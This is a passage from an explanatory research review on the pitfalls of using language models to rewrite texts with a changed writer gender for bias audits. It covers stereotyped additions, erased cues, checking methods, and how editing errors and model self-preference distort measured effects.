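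On two questions where identity was relevant but didn't determine the answer, such as views on immigration, they made 48 comparisons for each identity, using six measures of similarity for each question and model. The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 26 of the 48 comparisons for women and 32 for nonbinary people. Given a persona with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border" in its answer about immigration.

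Twenty-six out of 48 is only slightly more than half, and the effect disappeared in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a phrase is toxic. Whether editing is more like the open questions or the constrained tasks probably depends on the prompt. "Make it sound as if a woman wrote it" gives the model room to portray a woman, while "change the signature to Laura" gives it much less. Wang and colleagues found that names such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of real group members than the label "Black man" did, although a gap remained.

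They also found that models produce less variety within a group than its members do, and they link this to training, which rewards a model for predicting the most likely text. Messages from hundreds of different fathers could therefore become much alike when a model rewrites them as messages from mothers. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, report that generated portrayals of nonbinary and bisexual people were similarly narrow and focused on hardship.

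There is less direct evidence from rewriting. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts, mostly messages and notes, either in a journalistic style or to make them funnier. Neither instruction mentioned gender. In one text, the writer complains about a warden who caught them hunting on national park land, without indicating their own gender. GPT-4o's version describes a local hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. In another, a writer looks forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", and Gemini added a joke about making "an honest man out of me". Both edits add a stereotyped gender to the writer's identity.

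These errors seem uncommon. Together with several other unplanned errors, they affected 2.2 percent of the data. The journalistic prompt also turned first-person messages into reports about their writers, which made a pronoun hard to avoid. An edited message to a school would normally stay in the first person, so a stereotype would more likely appear as an added worry or apology than as a pronoun.

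### Erasure of the writer's own cues

Rewriting a text can also remove evidence of who wrote it. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, measured this loss in texts by people whose characteristics they knew. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite the texts using ordinary requests such as "Rephrase the following text", so any effect on the writer's apparent gender was unintended.

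For gender, age and political party, they used speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, equally split between women and men. They trained classifiers to predict these attributes from the original speeches, then ran the classifiers on the rewritten speeches. The table gives average F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

| Characteristic | Random guessing | Original speeches | Rewritten speeches |
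|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 |
| Party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 |

The classifiers lost about a third of their advantage over guessing when predicting gender, and most of it when predicting age. Some of this loss may have occurred because the classifiers had never seen rewritten speeches during training. A classifier often does worse on unfamiliar text even when the relevant information is still there. Retraining the classifiers on rewritten speeches would have shown how much of the information the rewriting had removed.

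But Sourati and colleagues also looked at particular kinds of words, which avoids this problem. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, by 0.25 standard deviations. After rewriting, the difference fell to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The difference in social words fell much less, from 0.36 to 0.28. Rewriting therefore appears to remove some signs of gender but leave others largely intact.

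When rewriting made a correct prediction of gender wrong, the new prediction was also "male" more often than expected from the true authors' genders. This shift was small but significant, and the shifts towards older speakers and Democrats were much larger. If the same drift occurs when a model edits a father's message to read as a mother's, it would weaken the requested change, and it would strengthen the opposite edit. Two prompts that differ only in the words "man" and "woman" could then produce edits of unequal strength. This remains a conjecture, because Sourati and colleagues didn't request changes of gender. Congressional speeches also differ greatly from messages to a school, and the records go back to the 1870s, when there were no women in Congress. A classifier trained on them may have learned differences between periods as well as between genders.

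Erasure matters most when the editor model has rewritten only one text of a pair. Suppose it rewrites a father's message as a mother's and removes his impatience and abbreviations. A tested model that ranks impatient messages as more urgent would give the mother's version a lower score, and the researcher would record a bias against women.

### Changes to spelling, length, tone and formatting

Some changes are not particularly connected to the writer's identity but can still affect the tested model. Sourati and colleagues measured some of these changes in 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released. They scored each text's complexity by combining measures of vocabulary with the average distance between grammatically related words, then compared how much the scores varied before and after rewriting.

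On the whole, complicated and simple texts became more alike. The statistically significant reductions in variance ranged from 21 to 50 percent, with the largest when Llama 3 rephrased the Reddit stories. When Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose, but not significantly.

The rewritten texts kept their meaning, according to the usual measure. When Sourati and colleagues compared embeddings of the original and rewritten texts, 87 percent of the similarity scores were above 0.95. In a small check on 20 pairs, four members of the team gave an average rating of 2.97 out of 3 for similarity of content. These figures don't measure style, and the same rewriting removed up to half of the variation in complexity.

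Length can change just as much. Pervez and Titus (2024), in *Inclusivity in Large Language Models*, asked three models to imagine being a researcher and rewrite 3,390 scientific abstracts. The correlation between the original and rewritten word counts was 0.86 for Mistral Large and 0.80 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only 0.35 for Claude 3 Opus, so the length of an original abstract only weakly predicted the length of Claude's version.

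Pervez and Titus also compared 946 abstracts by men with 418 by women, inferring the authors' gender from their names. They used t-statistics, which divide the difference between two averages by the uncertainty of that difference. A positive value means a feature was more common in men's abstracts.

| Feature | Original | Claude | Gemini | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive overall tone | 3.93 | 1.77 | 2.37 | 2.43 |
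| Polite words | 5.70 | 3.70 | 4.10 | 2.82 |
| Positive emotion words | 3.82 | 6.20 | 4.71 | 5.64 |

After rewriting, the t-statistics for the gender gap were smaller for tone and politeness and larger for positive emotion. Pervez and Titus mistakenly treat these values as multiples, stating for example that women used 5.86 times as many words as men because the t-statistic for word count was −5.86. A t-statistic shows how clearly two averages differ, not how many times larger one is. It can also rise when the texts within each group become more alike, even if the averages stay the same, and Sourati and colleagues did find greater uniformity. The larger values for positive emotion may therefore reflect a wider gap or only less variation around the same one. The results do show that the models didn't change every feature of men's and women's writing in proportion.

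Language models also change formatting, which is easier to see than their other changes but harder to summarize. GPT-4 replaced the hashtag in the teenage girl's tweet, and in the study by Kotek and colleagues, Gemini put asterisks around words for emphasis in a message that had none. A human reader might overlook these changes, but a model being tested processes every character and may not.

### Failed and inconsistent edits

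An edit can also fail to make the intended change, or make it in only some sentences. Kotek and colleagues provide the most relevant figures on gender, although most concern people described in a text, not its writer. They varied whether each text referred to its main person by name, occupation, title or family relationship, and whether it used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. They then counted how often the rewrite introduced a gender the original hadn't given, or changed one it had.

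The models got the gender wrong in less than 5 percent of cases when the original contained "he" or "she", but often got it wrong when the original contained "they" or no pronoun. The added pronouns followed stereotypes, so a nurse became "she" and a doctor "he". For people whose description suggested neither gender, the models chose "he" more often. In a text that called "Mrs. Thompson" "they" throughout, GPT-4o changed the pronoun to "she" in the narration but kept "they" inside a quotation.

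Models make few errors with explicit pronouns, so a clear statement of gender will probably survive rewriting when a researcher compares a mother's message with a father's. Rewriting looks less reliable for a third version in which the writer's gender is unknown, which a researcher may want as a neutral reference point. Gat and colleagues included "unknown" among the values GPT-4 had to produce, and the results of Kotek and colleagues suggest that models have trouble leaving gender open.

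The models also made errors when a text mentioned a partner, though not consistently. One text described Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband", making Eli a woman. In another, the author was about to call Joselyn "my wife", and the rewrite reported a resident announcing "their engagement" without adding a gender. The rewrite of the similar text about Kelsey made the author male. An editor model that assumes every couple is a man and a woman could change "my wife" to "my husband" when it turns a father into a mother, even if the researcher wanted the spouse to stay the same.

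The failures also depend on the content. The models sometimes replaced a specific gender with neutral language, for instance by turning "his card" into a phrase without a pronoun when the owner was a male florist. Kotek and colleagues saw this only when the person's gender went against the stereotype for the occupation or when there was no strong stereotype. An editor model with the same tendency would produce weaker edits for unexpected combinations, such as a mother who works as an engineer. Averaging over more messages wouldn't remove this error, because it affects unexpected combinations more than expected ones.

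Other edits change more of the text than necessary. *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals* (Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues, 2024) compared several models on edits meant to reverse a text's label with as few changes as possible, for example by turning a positive review into a negative one. The models wrote fluently but had difficulty keeping the changes small. They did best on the sentiment of reviews. On hate speech, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, they often failed to reverse the label at all.

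Language models sometimes fail to produce a usable edit. Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, tried to make non-sexist versions of 1,244 sexist texts. Polyjuice, an editor based on the early language model GPT-2, returned nothing for 553 of them. ChatGPT sometimes returned a standard refusal, and Flan-T5 sometimes returned the original text unchanged. If researchers discard these cases, the remaining texts may not be representative. For example, if a model refuses to edit angry messages more often than polite ones, the researchers will measure the effect of gender mainly on polite messages.

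### Edited texts as training data

Researchers also use edited texts to train classifiers. Suppose most sexist posts in a training set happen to mention engineering. A classifier may learn to treat the word "engineering" as a sign of sexism. If the training set also includes a version of each post with the sexism removed and the mention of engineering left in, the word no longer helps to predict the label. These edits change the sexism of a text and not its writer, but they let researchers compare human and model editing directly and measure the result.

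Sen and colleagues made this comparison for sexism and hate speech. For each task, they trained classifiers on datasets of equal size: original texts alone, originals plus human edits, originals plus edits from each of the three models, and originals plus a mixture of human and model edits. They then tested the classifiers on datasets from other sources, where shortcuts learned from the training data should help little.

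Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and the mixture did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came a close second to human ones, while those from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 were much less useful. Classifiers trained with human edits did worse than ordinary ones on texts from the original source, as one would expect if the edits had stopped them from relying on that source's peculiarities.

Many of the model edits didn't reverse the label, which was their main weakness. Given the sentence "I do not like female engineering teachers", Polyjuice replaced "engineering" with "managers", which left the sentence sexist and made it ungrammatical. ChatGPT changed the sentence to state no preference for female or male teachers, which removed the sexism but also replaced the writer's opinion. Sen and colleagues labeled every model edit as successful without checking, partly because they were using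 models to avoid manual work. Failed edits therefore entered the training data as sexist texts labeled "not sexist".

Sen and colleagues found signs of this when they estimated how much each text helped a classifier predict its label. Texts with negative values make the assigned label harder to predict, often because the label is wrong. The edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 contained little usable information by this measure. They recommend checking the labels of model edits before training on them.

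They used a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, so the ranking describes an early generation of editor models. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues compared human and model edits as training data, including edits by GPT-4, and still found a large gap. They link the gap to the models' failure to reverse labels in tasks such as hate speech detection. Safety training also discourages models from writing a hateful version of a harmless text, so the gap needn't be as large for edits of writer gender, which ask for nothing harmful.

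Even if every label in a dataset is correct, results on texts that a language model rewrote for another writer may not hold for texts by real people. Gat and colleagues trained their stance classifiers on tweets that GPT-4 had rewritten, so the classifiers learned how women and teenagers write largely from GPT-4's imitations of them. The test tweets also came from GPT-4. A classifier could learn to treat "OMG, like" as a sign of support for feminism and respond to it consistently in the test. Its measured sensitivity to the writer's age and gender would then be accurate for these tweets, but it might not apply to tweets that teenage girls actually wrote.

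## Checking edited texts before they are used

Researchers can prevent or catch some editing errors before the texts reach the tested model. The table shows two faulty edits of the father's message about the late bus. Both change "dad" to "mom" as requested, but one also adds a stereotype and the other also corrects the father's spelling.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Original | "Bus was 40 mins late AGAIN. im at work til 6 so call my cell. Leos dad" |
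| Stereotyped edit | "Bus was 40 mins late AGAIN and i was worried sick. im at work til 6 so call my cell. Leos mom" |
| Corrected edit | "The bus was 40 minutes late again. I'm at work until 6, so call my cell. Leo's mom" |

### Editing instructions

A more restrictive prompt might have prevented both errors. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, wrote detailed rules for editing short questions about two people, such as which of them uses drugs. The edits changed or removed an attribute of the people described, not of a writer. The editor model, Qwen3.5-27B, had to:

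- change only the clause that states the attribute;
- add no new fact about the people;
- separate attributes that share a phrase, so that changing the gender of "a gay man" gives "a gay woman";
- never return the text unchanged;
- comment on whether the edited question still makes sense, then answer yes or no.

When the model removed an attribute, it also had to reread the whole text to check that the attribute was gone from every sentence and that everything else was still there.

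These questions were unusually easy to edit because most attributes had their own clause, such as "Person 1 is Asian." Luo and colleagues had also relabeled the people as Person 1 and Person 2 beforehand because the model often confused which answer referred to which person. Real messages are less neatly structured. For the school, a similar prompt might be: "Change only the words that state the writer's gender. Add no facts, feelings or apologies. Keep all spelling, capitals and punctuation."

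Examples in a prompt can cause a model to add content to the texts it edits. Fryer and colleagues gave their editor model seven examples about transgender people, the last two of which mentioned beauty pageants and a weightlifter from New Zealand. When the model then edited 100 other comments, its responses contained 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand. These references disappeared when the prompt used general examples of rewriting instead.

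A model may make mistakes in an edit even when the instruction is clear. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, asked ChatGPT to swap only the gendered words in the opening of *The Great Gatsby*. It correctly changed the pronouns for a dog but left a Finnish woman who cooks breakfast as a woman. Draelos attributes the missed swap to gender bias in the model, which is plausible, but a single example can't establish the cause.

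### Comparing the words

A word-level diff lists every difference between the original and the edited text. For the stereotyped edit, it lists two differences, the added worry and the change from "dad" to "mom". For the corrected edit, it lists eight, only one of which was requested. The diff doesn't separate wanted changes from unwanted ones, so someone still has to read the list. It also misses cues that should have changed but didn't, like the Finnish woman, because it lists only changed words.

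Reading the list of changes is impractical for long texts. *Pride and Prejudice* contains 14,257 gendered words, so a few errors would be easy to miss among thousands of intended changes. Draelos instead swaps words using more than 930 fixed mappings, which prevents changes to any other words. A language model only chooses between forms such as "him" and "his", and a program checks that its choice is allowed.

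A diff is more useful when an edit should change exactly one thing. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) edited the hospital notes of 1,001 intensive care patients, each time changing only the patient's gender, age, ethnicity or a single vital sign. They ran a diff on every replacement and had a person review anything unexpected. They also checked the notes by hand and corrected the errors they found. About 5 percent of the vital signs that a language model had extracted from the notes were wrong. The demographic replacements, which used values from the hospital's structured records, had no errors. These are error rates for extracting numbers and substituting known values, not for free rewriting.

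Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) relied more heavily on a language model in *MEDEQUALQA*. They had Llama 3.1 405B swap the patient's gender in 2,000 medical exam questions and told it not to change any medical facts, numbers, diagnoses or answer options. Physicians marked the decisive phrases in each case, about 12 per question, which established which findings mattered but not whether the edited questions still contained them. Ghosh and colleagues report no check of the swaps and instead cite earlier research on gender in machine translation.

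One of the study's published examples suggests that a diff would have been worthwhile. GPT-4.1 answered two versions of a question about a three-year-old with breathing problems. For the version about a girl, it described the chest x-ray as "not shown" and recommended asthma treatment. For the version with "they", which a different program had written, it listed the x-ray findings and concluded that the child had inhaled an object. GPT-4.1 may have overlooked the findings in the first version, but if they were missing from the text, the difference in treatment was not caused by gender. The study also included versions with one decisive phrase deleted, so versions may have been mismatched.

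### Attribute classifiers

An attribute classifier takes only the edited text and estimates how likely the text is to have a given attribute. It can detect an edit that failed completely, such as a message that should now be from a mother but is still signed "Leos dad". It has more trouble with implicit references.

Fryer and colleagues edited online comments to remove references to Islam, Judaism, transgender people, or gay, lesbian and bisexual people. These were the topics of the comments, not attributes of their writers. They trained a classifier to detect remaining references and discarded edits that it scored above 0.5. Human raters then checked edits that had passed. Their instructions define an implicit reference as one that identifies a group without naming it, such as "bathroom bill" for transgender people, or a mention of a man's date with "his boyfriend", which shows that he is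 attracted to men. The raters found that only 67 percent of the edits about Islam were free of references, along with 58 percent of those about Judaism, 55 percent of those about sexual orientation and 44 percent of those about transgender people.

For writer gender, a classifier can also favor stereotyped edits. Suppose a classifier learned from real messages that women use the word "worried" somewhat more often than men. It might give a stereotyped edit containing that word a 95 percent probability of being by a woman, and give an edit that changes only "dad" to "mom" 88 percent. A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring version, or only those above 90 percent, would keep the stereotyped edit and discard the other. Fryer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the classifier only to reject edits, not to rank them.

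Real writing is harder to classify than this selection process allows for, as Sourati and colleagues found with congressional speeches. If a classifier recognized almost every edited text as a woman's even with the signature hidden, the edits would probably be more stereotypical than real women's writing. It makes more sense to hide explicit statements of gender from the classifier and aim for edited texts that score in the same range as real women's messages.

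### Whether the correct answer is still the same

A label check determines whether an edit changed the answer that the tested model should give. It requires both texts and the labeling rule. Fryer and colleagues asked raters whether an edited comment should have the same toxicity label as the original. In an example from their guidelines, "Can't trust a Christian, they don't have morals" is toxic, but replacing "Christian" with "velociraptor" makes it harmless.

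The check also detects edits that make no sense. Ghosh and colleagues used a question about a baby delivered to a 26-year-old woman, and they instructed the model to change "woman" to "man". If the model followed that instruction literally, the edited question would describe a man giving birth.

For *Counter-GAP*, Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023) took passages from novels in which "he" or "she" could refer to either of two characters, and used rules to swap the characters' names and all gendered words. Three people marked whom the pronoun referred to in each version. If the majority answer differed between versions of a passage, Xie and colleagues discarded all of them. After this and other exclusions, 1,002 of the 2,585 passages remained.

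Both faulty edits of the bus message would pass a label check, because the school should reply just as quickly to either. The check misses any change that affects the tested model's score without affecting the correct answer.

A language model used as the judge may share the bias being studied. If it also rates mothers' messages as less urgent, it may report that the edit changed the correct answer, and the researcher would then discard the pairs most likely to reveal the bias. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes a useful test of such judges, in which gendered terms are replaced with neutral ones to see whether the judge's ratings change.

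### Similarity and fluency scores

Similarity scores also compare the original with the edit, but they give a single number. Fryer and colleagues required edits to score above 0.5 on both BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the two texts share, and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of their words. These scores can be used to detect edits that depart too far from the original, but not to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

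For someone mainly worried about stereotypes, BLEU ranks the two faulty edits in the wrong order. The stereotyped edit scores 0.66 and would pass, since the added words leave most of the original word sequences intact. The corrected edit scores 0.23 and would fail, because each corrected word interrupts several sequences.

Length limits have the same weakness. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, changed the gender of people described in professional biographies. Claude Opus made the edits, with instructions to leave even awkward phrasing alone, and could declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet judged each result, and Claude Opus had one chance to correct any that failed. The edits also had to pass five automatic checks, one of which required the new word count to be between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original.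 The stereotyped bus message would just pass this check, because it has 22 words and the original has 17, a ratio of 1.29.

A fluency score usually measures the probability a language model assigns to the text. It can identify garbled sentences, but correct spelling also raises the score, so the corrected bus message would likely score higher than the father's own wording. Reasonable texts can also score lower just for being unusual. For example, a message from a mother who repairs trucks may score lower than one from a father who does, because the combination is rarer in the model's training data. Matton and colleagues note that changing an attribute to one value may take only a small, natural substitution, while another value requires a longer or less fluent rewrite. Fryer and colleagues told raters to judge fluency relative to the original and to accept the grammar typical of internet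 comments, which avoids penalizing informal writers.

### Small edits and complete edits

Strict similarity limits can conflict with the purpose of the edit. Suppose the father's message also says, "The other dads at the stop are fed up too." Changing only the signature leaves a hint that the writer is a man. Changing "dads" to "moms" removes the hint but also changes who the message says is waiting at the stop.

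Fryer and colleagues found this conflict when they compared three ways of editing 200 comments about Islam: deleting words from a list, substituting Christian terms, and rewriting with the language model LaMDA. They counted an edit as successful if raters judged that it was fluent, did not refer to Islam, had the same correct label as the original, and was reasonably similar to it in meaning.

| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Successful | Successful with no unnecessary change |
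|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| Substitution | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% | 0% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% | 14.1% |

Deletion made no unnecessary changes when it worked, but it often left broken sentences. Substitution did best on this topic because its word list suited it. On the other three topics, substitution did about as well as LaMDA, though with only 20 comments per topic. Substitution can also leave a reference to the sensitive attribute. For example, "cisgender athletes", used in place of "transgender athletes", still refers to the debate about transgender people.

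LaMDA could make several related changes at once, and these sometimes went further than intended. In a comment about Muslim women and headscarves, it replaced the headscarves with yarmulkes, the caps worn by Jewish men. To keep the sentence coherent, it also changed "woman" to "man", so the edit to religion changed gender too. Draelos describes a similar problem with a man in *The Great Gatsby* who has shaving lather on his cheekbone. When Draelos changed him to a woman, she moved the lather to the character's ankle, although women in the 1920s rarely shaved their legs.

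The automatic filter tended to favor edits that were too small. LaMDA produced up to 16 versions of each comment, and Fryer and colleagues kept the one ranked most similar to the original. Across the four topics, 200 of the 387 selected versions failed human rating. In 105 of those cases, a rater found a plausible version that the filter had ranked lower.

### Human ratings

People can consider the whole text and notice implications that automatic scores miss. Fryer and colleagues had three members of their team rate the edits without knowing which method had produced them. The raters scored how similar each edit was in meaning to the original text, from 0 to 4. At least two people rated each edit, and a third settled disagreements.

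| Score | What changed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Only what was necessary | "a prayer" |
| 3 | A similar or neutral substitute | "a Christian prayer to God" |
| 2 | An extra detail or a changed meaning | Adds "Since we're in Portland" |
| 1 | Major unnecessary changes | "What's all this about meetings and prayers?" |
| 0 | Everything | "By the banks of the Seine." |

An edit needed a score of 2 to pass, so adding "i was worried sick" would be acceptable. Requiring a score of 3 would probably exclude it, but would also lower the success rate of LaMDA's edits about Islam from 62.3 to 39.3 percent.

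Raters may not notice a stereotyped addition if they share the stereotype. Someone who expects mothers to worry may find it natural for a mother's message to sound worried. Agreement between raters doesn't show that they caught such additions. Suppose two people review 100 edits. Both reject the same 10 for obvious mistakes and approve the other 90, including 20 with stereotyped additions. They agree on every edit, but more than a fifth of the edits they approved are faulty.

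This matters for interpreting audits such as *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which adds attributes to people described in existing bias tests, for example by changing "female employee" to "older female employee". GPT-5.2 checked every edit, and two experts then reviewed a tenth of those it approved and passed 93.5 percent of them. The experts' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.897 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the remaining texts have the same failure rate, about 30,000 of the 479,066 edits contain an error that the experts would recognize. The audit provides no way to estimate how many contain errors that neither expert would recognize.

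Fryer and colleagues recommend a diverse group of reviewers. Their own raters were all white citizens of Western countries, and they note that this may have influenced which substitutions the raters considered neutral. Raters would probably also be more likely to notice a worry added by the edit if asked to list every fact or feeling that appears only in the edited text than if asked whether the text sounds natural.

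### Counting the words an editor adds

A stereotyped edit may seem harmless in one message but form an obvious pattern across a thousand. To look for such patterns, a researcher can take messages by real women and men, have the editor model change the writer's gender in both directions, and use a diff to collect the added words. Before counting these words, the researcher should remove those that the gender change requires, such as "mom" and "husband".

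| Text | Uses of "worried" | Total words |
|---|---|---|
| Words added when men's messages became women's | 90 | 12,000 |
| Words added when women's messages became men's | 15 | 10,000 |
| Original messages by women | 120 | 100,000 |
| Original messages by men | 80 | 100,000 |

A smoothed log-odds ratio measures how strongly the word is associated with one direction of editing:

log-odds ratio = ln[ (a + 1) / (A − a + 1) ] − ln[ (b + 1) / (B − b + 1) ]

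Here a is the number of times the editor added the word when changing men to women, and A is the total number of words it added in that direction. The letters b and B are the same counts for changing women to men. Adding 1 keeps the result finite when a word never appears in one direction. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) uses this kind of smoothing to compare words in targeted messages that language models wrote, though the fractions in its worked example give an odds ratio of about 2.93, not the 2.47 it reports.

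For "worried", the calculation is ln(91 / 11,911) − ln(16 / 9,986) = 1.56, so the odds that an added word is "worried" are about 4.8 times as high when the editor writes as a woman. The same formula gives 0.40 for the original messages, or odds about 1.5 times as high for women, so the editor greatly exaggerates a modest difference between women and men.

The ratio for added words isn't directly comparable with the ratio for whole messages, so it helps to count the finished texts as well. If the edits removed no existing uses of "worried" and left the total length about the same, the men's edited messages contain 80 + 90 = 170 uses, more than the 120 in the real women's messages they are meant to resemble.

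Matching the real women's rate wouldn't make the edits correct, because those women may have been writing about more worrying events. The audit also misses stereotypes that don't depend on a particular word. For example, changing "Call me today" to "Could someone call me today?" makes the writer sound more deferential but adds only common words. Also counting the words the editor removes would detect some erased cues, such as the father's "AGAIN". Testing thousands of words will produce some large ratios by chance, so a researcher should confirm any striking result on new messages.

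### Testing for systematic differences

Editing may also affect the tested model in ways that none of these checks is designed to detect. Xie and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing a model's accuracy on passages with the characters' original genders and on the same passages with the genders swapped. Half of the original passages had a male pronoun and half had a female one, so swapping did not change the overall balance of genders. If the model found the edited passages systematically harder or easier, the swapping itself was the likely cause.

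Across four models, accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But swapping gender made the models' performance inconsistent 1.5 to 4.8 points more often than swapping names within a gender did. Xie and colleagues also tested whether this inconsistency depended on the original gender. The correlations ranged from −0.030 to −0.083, which they describe as not significant. With 1,002 sets of passages, however, a correlation as large as 0.083 in either direction would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. That correlation was for BERT-base, for which changing the gender affected correctness in 23.3 percent of comparisons when the original pronoun was female and 18.3 percent when it was male. The passages may explain this difference, since the rules for swapping were the same in both directions.

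The same test would work for the school's messages if half came from women and half from men. If the originals had an average urgency score of 0.50 and the edits 0.44, rewriting would have lowered the scores regardless of gender. But errors that depend on the direction of the edit can cancel out. If the editor made messages sound less urgent when rewriting them as a woman's and more urgent when rewriting them as a man's, the two averages could be identical, while every pair would appear to show that the school's model favors men.

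## How editing errors distort measured sensitivity

Even after careful checking, an edited text may contain changes to something other than the writer's gender that affect the tested model's score. How much these changes distort the measured effect of gender depends on whether they differ between male-to-female and female-to-male edits.

Let t be the true effect on the score of changing a message's writer from a man to a woman. When the editor model rewrites a man's message as a woman's, its off-target changes shift the score by a further amount, a. When it rewrites a woman's message as a man's, they shift the score by b. The measured changes are:

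man to woman: t + a

woman to man: −t + b

With equal numbers of edits in each direction, a researcher can reverse the sign of the woman-to-man change and average the two. This gives a balanced signed estimate:

[(t + a) − (−t + b)] / 2 = t + (a − b) / 2

Suppose the true effect in the school's model is 0.02 in favor of mothers. The table shows what a researcher would measure with different editing errors.

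| Editing errors | a | b | Man to woman | Woman to man | Balanced estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Equal in both directions | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Larger for new mothers' versions | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.035 |
| Opposite | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Hiding the effect | −0.04 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Reversing the effect | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

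Equal errors could arise if the editor corrects everyone's spelling and the school's model scores correctly spelled messages 0.05 higher. A study that edited only fathers' messages would then report an effect of 0.07 instead of the true 0.02, while a balanced study would get the right answer.

The analysis has to keep this balance too. If men wrote a share p of the original messages and the researcher pools all the pairs, the estimate is t + p·a − (1 − p)·b. Parents who write to a school might well be mostly mothers. If fathers wrote 20 percent of the messages and both errors are 0.05, the estimate is 0.02 + 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.01, and the model appears to favor fathers.

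Adding the two measured changes gives a + b, because the true effect cancels. A sum far from zero suggests that the edits changed something besides gender, but doesn't prove it, since gender may matter more in fathers' messages than in mothers'. A sum of zero doesn't rule out editing errors. If the editor adds worry to mothers' messages and removes it from fathers', the errors cancel in the sum, and the scores are the same as if gender had a true effect of 0.05. Stereotyped edits are likely to cause this problem, because a stereotype about women usually also contrasts them with men. More messages wouldn't help, because a and b are average errors and don't shrink as the sample grows.

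### When the tested model prefers machine-written text

The editor may shift scores just by making a text read like a language model's work. The best evidence comes from research on hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 résumés written by people before language models became common. They had each model they tested write a new summary for every résumé, then choose between its own summary and the person's. After statistical controls for length, tone and other signs of quality, five larger models favored their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. The highest figure, for GPT-4o, corresponds to choosing its own summary about 91 percent of the time.

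In a further experiment, closer to editing for gender, the model revised the person's own summary instead of writing a new one, improving the wording while preserving the qualifications. Most models still preferred the version they had revised. The preference was weaker overall, though it exceeded 90 points for some models.

The school's model scores one message at a time, and a small preference can decide a direct comparison but barely change separate scores. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) measured separate scores. Eleven models wrote cover letters for the same candidates, and nine of them rated every letter from 1 to 10. When the raters also saw the candidate's CV, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates, and GPT-5-mini scored its own 0.19 points above its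 average. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no preference for its own letters.

The preference can extend to related models. Without the CV, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own letters 2.1 places above the midpoint on average, and those of Gemini 3 Flash 1.9 places above it. In one test in *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark for stories that mix languages, GPT-5.6-Sol overrated its own stories and those of other GPT models by about the same amount, relative to human ratings.

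Choosing an editor from another company may therefore help, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a model unrelated to the editor could still react to the same changes in style. Pagan and colleagues found that models from different companies largely agreed on whose letters were best when they saw only the letters. The researchers traced these preferences mainly to measurable features of the writing, such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement. Once they accounted for these features, which model had written a letter explained almost nothing more.

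None of these studies changed gender, and Pagan and colleagues removed gender markers from the CVs. A preference for polished applications also doesn't imply that the school's model would score polished messages as more urgent, since an angry message full of mistakes may seem more pressing. Whether machine-written style raises or lowers the score, its effect appears in both a and b. The effect cancels in a balanced estimate only if the editor changes the style equally in both directions.

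Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's preference from 82 to 61 points by telling it to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. A hiring company could use such an instruction, but in an audit it would change the behavior of the model being tested. Auditors could instead compare two texts that have both gone through the editor, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does by rewriting each text a second time.

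### Why absolute changes and flips stay above zero

Errors that average to zero don't bias a signed estimate, but they increase the mean absolute change. Suppose off-target changes raise half of the scores by 0.05 and lower the other half by 0.05. If the true effect of gender is 0.02, the measured changes are +0.07 and −0.03. Their signed mean is the correct 0.02, but their absolute mean is 0.05. If gender has no effect, the measured changes are +0.05 and −0.05, and the absolute mean is still 0.05. In this example, gender changes the absolute mean only if its true effect is larger than the errors.

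Flip rates have a similar problem even with perfect edits, because a language model may give different answers to the same text. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out exactly how this affects a yes-or-no decision. Let p be the probability that the tested model calls the father's version urgent, and q the probability that it calls the mother's version urgent. If the model reads each version once:

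expected flip rate = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)²

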